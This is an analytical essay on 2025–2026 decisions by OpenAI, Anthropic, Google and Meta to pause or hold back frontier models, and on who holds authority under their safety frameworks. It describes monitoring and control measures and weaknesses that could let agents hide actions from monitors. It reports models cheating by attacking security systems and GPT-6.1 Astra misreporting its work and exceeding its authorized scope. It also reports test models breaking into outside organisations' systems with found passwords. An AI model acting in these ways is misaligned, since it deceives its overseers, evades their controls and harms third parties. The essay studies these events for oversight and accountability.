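OpenAI can also lift a halt once it has specified what adequate protection would be, even if it hasn't built that protection yet. A further clause requires that a Critical model's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development. By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and it says the Astra work that continued met them. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard and OpenAI had written them by 7 August, it complied with the wording of the rule even on the strict reading. The company hasn't disclosed when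 it wrote them, so the public record doesn't establish whether it complied.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, set out what safeguards for such a model must achieve. It therefore never publicly classed Astra as Critical while that standard was still missing. OpenAI controls when the label applies, so it can wait until the standard is finished. If the halt began as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level, delaying the label would no longer delay the halt, but the rule would also stop some models that later turn out to be below that level.

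### From the Critical label to release in two days

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman presented it to reporters as a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the model and strengthening its safeguards for several weeks, so the decision was less hurried than the two-day gap makes it look. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release in the same post.

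Further testing had changed the assessment of Astra from "may be Critical" to "is Critical". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

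OpenAI then had to show that it could control the risks of criminals using Astra and of Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. For criminal use, it tested requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring systems to catch the rest, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how many requests would get past all the safeguards.

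To test for unrequested actions, OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, without the safeguards used in its public version. Astra never did, which is a large improvement, although a model could also score zero because it recognised the test. OpenAI added monitors to the public version that can automatically stop a suspicious action.

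OpenAI also chose to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first. Wider access for defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned other users that the safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, using the wording of its release rule. The launch met the rule if the people with the authority to make that judgement made it. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made a recommendation, who accepted the residual risk, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee saw the decision beforehand. OpenAI's own systems were still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when the company announced its conclusion. It could have postponed the launch if the attacks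 had revealed a serious problem, but it had already told the public what to expect.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, including Astra's, later resigned. In his resignation essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His complaint is about the industry's culture, so it doesn't settle whether this launch was a mistake, but he knew the evidence for the launch unusually well.

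### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

In August, OpenAI also introduced a standing rule that lets staff stop an activity without waiting for an executive. Under the rule, detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.

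If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For example, if the system detects something at 10:00 and sends the alert at 10:30, the teams should clear the run or stop it by 11:00.

The 30-minute rule requires whoever wants to continue to show that nothing is wrong. If the teams are still arguing when the time runs out, the activity should stop. When the two employees wrote to executives, the burden of proof was on them, and testing continued because they had not persuaded anyone that something was wrong. Under the rule, an engineer can also call a halt without accusing colleagues of recklessness, because uncertainty is reason enough.

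The rule covers all use of Astra with tools, and all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It will stop some harmless work. It also depends on the detectors, because if they miss a model, the time limit never starts. Although the standard of proof is high, OpenAI says only that it "expects" the teams to pause. The August post doesn't explain who decides if the research team considers an alert false and the security team disagrees, or who may restart the run.

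### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new requirements, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI says it contained the incident. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them internally, then looked for what needed fixing. In August, by contrast, it had let work continue if the work met the new requirements.

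Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, including some that would have let them reach the internet. The company fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

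OpenAI said its agents had not discovered a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is weaker than finding no route at all. It also covers only what these agents found in the time they had, so a stronger model might find more. OpenAI knew that no search could prove its systems secure and chose to restart once the easy hidden routes seemed closed. That may have been reasonable, but the company has not explained who decided this was enough.

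Outside assessors had reason to be cautious. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI published its own account of the restart a day later, three weeks after training had resumed, so outside criticism of the conditions for restarting could only affect later decisions.

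OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage but does not estimate how large. It cites the pause as the kind of choice it has to make without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on proposals by Altman and Brockman.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

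While that pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI described the cancellation as separate from the pause, because GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with Maxwell Zeff of the Wall Street Journal. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length.

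According to Jain, the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its "scope authorization", the limits of what a user has allowed it to do. It would continue with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

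The second fault involves a trade-off between staying within scope and finishing tasks. Users want an agent that completes long jobs without constant supervision. An agent that stops to ask whenever its permission is unclear will leave more jobs unfinished, but one trained to finish no matter what may treat a missing permission as just another obstacle. An agent can sometimes do both. In the tests with a tempting way to cheat, the original Astra never took it and still solved some of the tasks, though it left others unsolved. OpenAI could therefore reasonably expect a successor to be both capable and restrained.

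OpenAI had good reason to take this step backwards seriously. It had justified releasing the original Astra partly on the grounds that the model respected restrictions and tended to stay within its authorized scope. The framework also lets the company argue that a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. Both arguments were weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra.

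Altman described the decision differently on CNBC, as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, because few customers want an agent that misreports its work. But they have different consequences for accountability, because a company can drop a disappointing product whenever it likes, while a safety decision should leave a record of the evidence and reasoning. The public explanation included no scores or preset limit that the model had exceeded, so it's hard to predict what OpenAI would do with a model that was only slightly worse.

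The cost to OpenAI is equally hard to estimate. It had released the original Astra less than a month earlier, and thezvi argues that the company could skip one update in such a rapid series without much harm. He also thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position with its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI hopes to recover part of its investment by putting the same base model through more reinforcement learning. It is also slightly unclear whether the release was cancelled or delayed. Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping it, but on 18 November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

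### What OpenAI must now show before work proceeds

Under OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, the safety case for a frontier reinforcement learning run should cover how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The guidelines apply only to training, not to internal use or release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so they would not have covered the decision to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

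The team should look for training tasks that reward cheating and fix them, using both AI agents and human reviewers. It should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks the run. Such a fixed consequence would be a notable change, since developers have mostly handled this problem by interpreting the results more cautiously. For containment, the team should repeatedly attack its own systems and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. Monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible.

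*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the review process. Someone outside the training team writes a "dissent report" with any flaws they find in the safety case and their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

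This is much more power than the SAG has over releases, where it can only advise. A single doubtful reviewer can stop a run, and the dissent report ensures that the reviewers have read the case against it. But some of the people with a veto also lead the research that a veto would delay, so the arrangement's independence depends heavily on the head of safety, a post that changed hands shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines. A veto also works only if the chief executive is willing to respect it.

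The guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI would consider both in that person's performance review, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. This is the clearest answer OpenAI has given on who is accountable for a bad decision. Whether it encourages caution depends on how the company rates a leader who delays a run over a danger that never appears.

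Approval would not be permanent. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, because the 30-minute rule depends on people answering their pagers and could fail if they don't. If a model turns out to be misaligned, OpenAI should be able to trace where it has used that model's output, for instance to train or grade other models.

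The board's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety cases, and auditors would get enough access to check the claims in them. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings. The company said in September that it was already putting the guidelines into practice but expected to revise them. So far, they are a statement of what OpenAI believes it should do, and the company has announced no penalty for starting a run without following them.

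By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety reviews before internal use and before release, in which reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model behaves, and it no longer gives frontier models live internet access in training. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on evidence that the model is aligned. It also tests whether monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, since a model that conceals its intentions is harder to supervise at every stage.

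Altman and Brockman have since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. At the first such level, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI says gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the requirement and what role governments would play.

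## How did Anthropic, Google and Meta decide to hold models back?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed either a security failure or a worrying test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also held models back for both reasons, but its most discussed delay, which it explained in November 2026, did not follow an incident. Google and Meta have each held back a model, but the public knows much less about why.

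### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to create biological weapons. The model was about to launch, rivals were hurrying to release their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful.

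That pause lasted a few days and ended after a clear test result. Three months later, Anthropic had no such clear answer about Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic sorted its models by AI Safety Level (ASL). A model at ASL-2 might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, so in May 2025 it released the model with ASL-3 protections, including measures to block dangerous answers and prevent theft of the model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that a user could try to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

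Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decision. They didn't have to stop anything, because the protections were ready at launch, but the safeguards have since gotten in the way of legitimate work. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's remark that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

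Critics objected that Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4. In its first policy, from 2023, the company promised to do this by the time it reached ASL-3, and to include the test results that would serve as warning signs. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the May 2025 policy described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Anthropic also said it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. That may well have been correct, but outsiders couldn't check it without published warning signs.

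### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June because it was worried about their skill at hacking. In between, only a small group of partners working on defence against cyberattacks could use them, and the public learned of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic ended the restriction once it had stronger safeguards against the models' misuse for hacking. In *AI #172*, on the thezvi blog, Zvi describes the June release of Claude Fable 5 as the moment the public got a Mythos-class model.

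Amodei defended this decision in October, in reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI. In a post that Constantin quotes, he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The estimate is plausible, but it comes from the person defending the decision, and he gave no figure in money or weeks.

The benefit is no easier to measure. The restriction let defenders start looking for flaws before attackers had the same tool. But an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The head start therefore lasted months at most, and whether it was worth the lost lead depends on how many flaws the partners repaired in that time.

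The safeguards that ended the restriction have a weakness, because a request to attack a program can look much like a request to protect it. In *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of a pause in Fable's deployment, Zvi argues that a filter can't separate the two cleanly. Attackers can disguise their requests as defensive ones if the filter allows those, and blocking every similar request would take away much of the model's ability to write code.

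### The halt in summer 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing. The company's staff had discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic gave more detail on its testing failures in the share-listing documents it filed on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes four models that left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic said this happened because an error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the environment connected to the internet, despite instructions to disable access. In one session, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a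 stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and opened someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

It then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. In its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic put the training pause at several weeks. Models had already broken into other people's systems, and the company knew which mistake had let them out, so nobody had to forecast a harm.

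Anthropic had less evidence for its next decision while the evaluations were suspended. But it had halted only part of its work, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

### What Anthropic delayed in the autumn

Amodei disclosed the next set of decisions on 30 November, in an essay on how to slow AI development. It covers four measures:

- Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
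- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It will try out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" can help with research on making future models more capable.

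News reports sometimes confused the pretraining delay with the hold on releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opens by describing a six-week delay to a release. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, and the hold on releases has no announced end date.

Anthropic made the decision before the essay was published. In its October filing, it disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month, apparently the same delay. It said then that the purpose was to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. By the end of November, Amodei was saying that the delay was meant both to secure the weights and to improve alignment. Preventing theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable commercial asset, so a company that cared only about profit might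 have accepted some of this delay, but profit alone is a weaker explanation for delaying to work on alignment.

### Why Anthropic delayed without an incident

Anthropic delayed pretraining "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in an Associated Press report on WPXI. In other words, the company raised the standard it had to meet before training, found that it did not yet meet it, and waited. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the delay.

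The hold on releases had a more definite cause, which was that a safeguard fell short. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had checked its misuse classifiers and "found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The hold didn't stop everything, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and uses a newer model internally. The hold may concern that model or a later one.

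In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he added that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

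Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would notice if it weren't. This matters for the six-week delay because someone who thinks the danger is manageable will treat it as time to finish a list of improvements, while a doubter will ask what result would make Anthropic wait a year, and the company hasn't named one.

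Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train or run models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For alignment, it is improving its training data and environments. It is also checking, before it adopts each major change in method, whether the change would make a model harder to monitor.

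The transfers of engineers from pretraining to security work are the most persuasive evidence that the delay is more than a change of date. They slow the next model even after its pretraining begins. The count of 18,000 repairs is less informative because it doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's approach had led it to accept "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", and he called the six weeks "very substantial". He explained that the leading US companies usually stay within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months.

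He also thinks the US lead over China limits how long a delay should be. In September, he warned that if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six weeks is well within this limit, so by his own reasoning Anthropic could wait considerably longer before giving up the US lead.

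The faster development moves, the more progress a developer forgoes with each week it holds a model back. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). On the central estimate, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. The loss could be smaller if the staff and chips produce something useful in the meantime.

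Anthropic has not given a figure for the cost of the delay. It warned investors in the filing that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this doesn't show that investors expected the delay to cost nothing. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes.

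The filing and the essay suggest different things about how much Anthropic would give up on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concluded from the filing that the company would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too, and that it was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. The delay is a modest counterexample, since Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else to act. It also partly meets a challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump official, who in September dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

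### Who decides when the delay is over

Amodei writes that Anthropic can extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He does not name the people who must be satisfied or set a test for them to apply.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see pretraining begin. The blog's author still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident of a delay, but they can't check how long it was or whether the work justified it. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with what it calls "employee-like access". They could check both the length and the justification if Anthropic showed them the plans and let them publish their findings.

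The 14-day wait raises a similar problem. A model that has passed the checks for internal use can work on security, alignment and safety during the two weeks, so someone has to decide which projects count. That can be hard to decide, because a better way of finding errors in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't commit the company to keeping or publishing a log of which jobs use the new model.

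Waiting two weeks to use its newest model could still slow Anthropic down. METR thought that about 80% of the recent speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. Anthropic can keep using older models during the wait, so it loses the new model's improvement over the previous one for those two weeks. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen.

### Google's Argon and Meta's Muse

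Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to selected users, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Restricted access alone doesn't establish a safety motive, because companies also launch in stages to manage demand or to test a product on a few customers.

Google had a recent reason for caution. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had also endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay but said the details needed work. Neither fact proves why Google restricted Argon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With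 A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, the restriction did not slow the rest of the series much.

Meta's motive is clearer, though most other details of its decision are vaguer. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model hacked another company during a test by Irregular, an outside security firm, after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access. The incident may have contributed to the delay, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

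Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole does not need to slow down. His example supports the reasonable position that a company can hold back a model when it finds a problem with it, and that companies without that problem have no reason to stop. This approach also requires no agreement between competitors, which would be difficult to negotiate and enforce.

Amodei agrees with Zuckerberg that a complete halt is a bad idea, but he thinks voluntary caution is not enough, because a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. Zuckerberg's approach depends on every developer looking for problems and accepting delays when it finds them. Meta did this once, but that is little evidence of what a company with less money or a closer rival would do.

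### Three kinds of trigger

| Decision | Trigger | What the company held back | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A warning from safety staff | Release, for almost a week | Tests that found less ability than feared |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out help to novices | Dangerous answers; the launch went ahead | No end announced |
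| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | The models' hacking ability | General release | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Some evaluations and training environments | The training pause ended after several weeks |
| Anthropic's pretraining, autumn 2026 | No specific event | The start of training, for at least six weeks | Anthropic being satisfied with its progress |
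| Anthropic's general releases, autumn 2026 | Classifiers below the company's standard | New frontier models | Better classifiers |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Not established | General access | Not established |
| Muse, by September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Release | Not established |

When a test result causes a pause, another test can end it, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After an incident, the company can fix the fault and ask an outsider to try to reproduce it. A delay that starts because a company has raised its own standard has no similar check to mark its end, so commercial pressure can end it early without anyone outside noticing. But it is the only kind that can begin before there is any sign of trouble. By contrast, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests in the summer only after Claude had broken into other organisations.

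Anthropic published by far the most about the delay that had no trigger. Amodei's essay runs to more than 4,000 words and covers his motives, the work under way and the competitive cost, while Zuckerberg's explanation is only a general reference to safety and security. But even a long explanation can omit the number that would have changed a decision. Zvi makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the model that Anthropic released three weeks before the essay. In its biology tests, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Zvi agreed, but he wanted to know how high the number would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise.

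## Why do the rules name people and leave the verdict open?

Anthropic's policy gives no numerical answer to Zvi's question about Mythos 5.2. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the second biology threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about the risk. OpenAI's "halt further development" clause comes closer to a fixed verdict, but the company's leadership still decides when it applies.

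The case for doing it this way has four premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that will matter when a decision is due.
2. A capability threshold is a proxy for danger, so a harmless model may cross it and a dangerous one may stay below it.
3. A company tends to rewrite a rigid rule when the rule is about to cost it something.
4. A named decider gives other people someone to question.

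If these are true, a company should settle in advance who decides, what evidence they must see and who they must tell, and then let them judge the evidence when it arrives.

### Rules, standards and the missing judge

Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set when they issue it, and a standard as one whose content a court sets after someone has acted. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

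Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must settle the details beforehand, while standards take more work to use, because people must guess what a court would find reasonable. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and varies little, since lawmakers do the work once and everyone benefits afterwards. Standards suit conduct that is rare and varied, like the decision to release a frontier model.

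Anthropic's attempts to define one threshold show how much work it can take to write a rule. In February 2026, it set the threshold at models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic revised the wording to specify the first meaning. In July, it revised the wording again to exclude cases where progress stays steady but would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

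The July wording sets a numerical threshold. Roughly, Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic this autumn is close to that threshold, and its range falls on both sides. METR measured something slightly different, but even if the two measures matched, someone would have to decide whether the company had met the threshold.

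The first two premises are therefore well supported. But Kaplow's account assumes that a court applies the standard to someone else's conduct. When OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the chief executive both interprets those words and must obey them.

### Who decides what the text left out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from the fact that no contract covers everything that might happen. Someone must hold the residual right, the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. If a lease doesn't mention solar panels, the landlord usually decides whether the tenant may put them on the roof. It matters who holds this right, because the holder can use it for their own benefit.

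A frontier safety framework leaves much undecided, so who decides may affect the outcome more than how a threshold is worded. A chief executive who holds the residual right to decide can get the evidence quickly and give orders that staff will follow, but also gains from a release. The people a dangerous model might harm have no part in the arrangement.

Anthropic has partly addressed this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report on the company's risks by themselves. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the fact that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. It is sensible to require more approvals here because any company in a race can make that argument.

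Naming a decider also helps critics, as long as that person answers them. Amodei publicly answered a critic of the Mythos decision, while OpenAI's main posts about Astra refer only to "we". Critics gain little from a name in the rules if the company leaves it out when announcing the decision.

### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's policy is a good test of whether companies rewrite rigid rules. The company wrote at the policy's introduction in September 2023 that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Many readers took this as a firm promise.

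Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to act.

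Anthropic loosened other requirements too, often when they were about to apply or after it had missed them. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model would not add much to the risk. It began using ASL-3 protections that same month.

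The largest change came in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both that threshold and the pledge to pause. The rewrite had begun much earlier, though the timing looks bad. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he first pushed for it in February 2025.

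Anthropic replaced the pledge with several weaker or more conditional commitments:

- It recommends safety measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them all alone.
- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments".
- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.
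- It promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, but only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that every rival with such a model has the danger under control.

The conditions on the last promise are hard to meet, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The policy doesn't require a delay in the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Since April 2026, it has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other cases too, which Anthropic says it "would strongly consider." The autumn delays are more like these voluntary pauses.

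### Why Anthropic removed it, and how critics read the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, for example in biology, where its tests did not show whether the risk was low or high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

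Competition is part of all three. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. An executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

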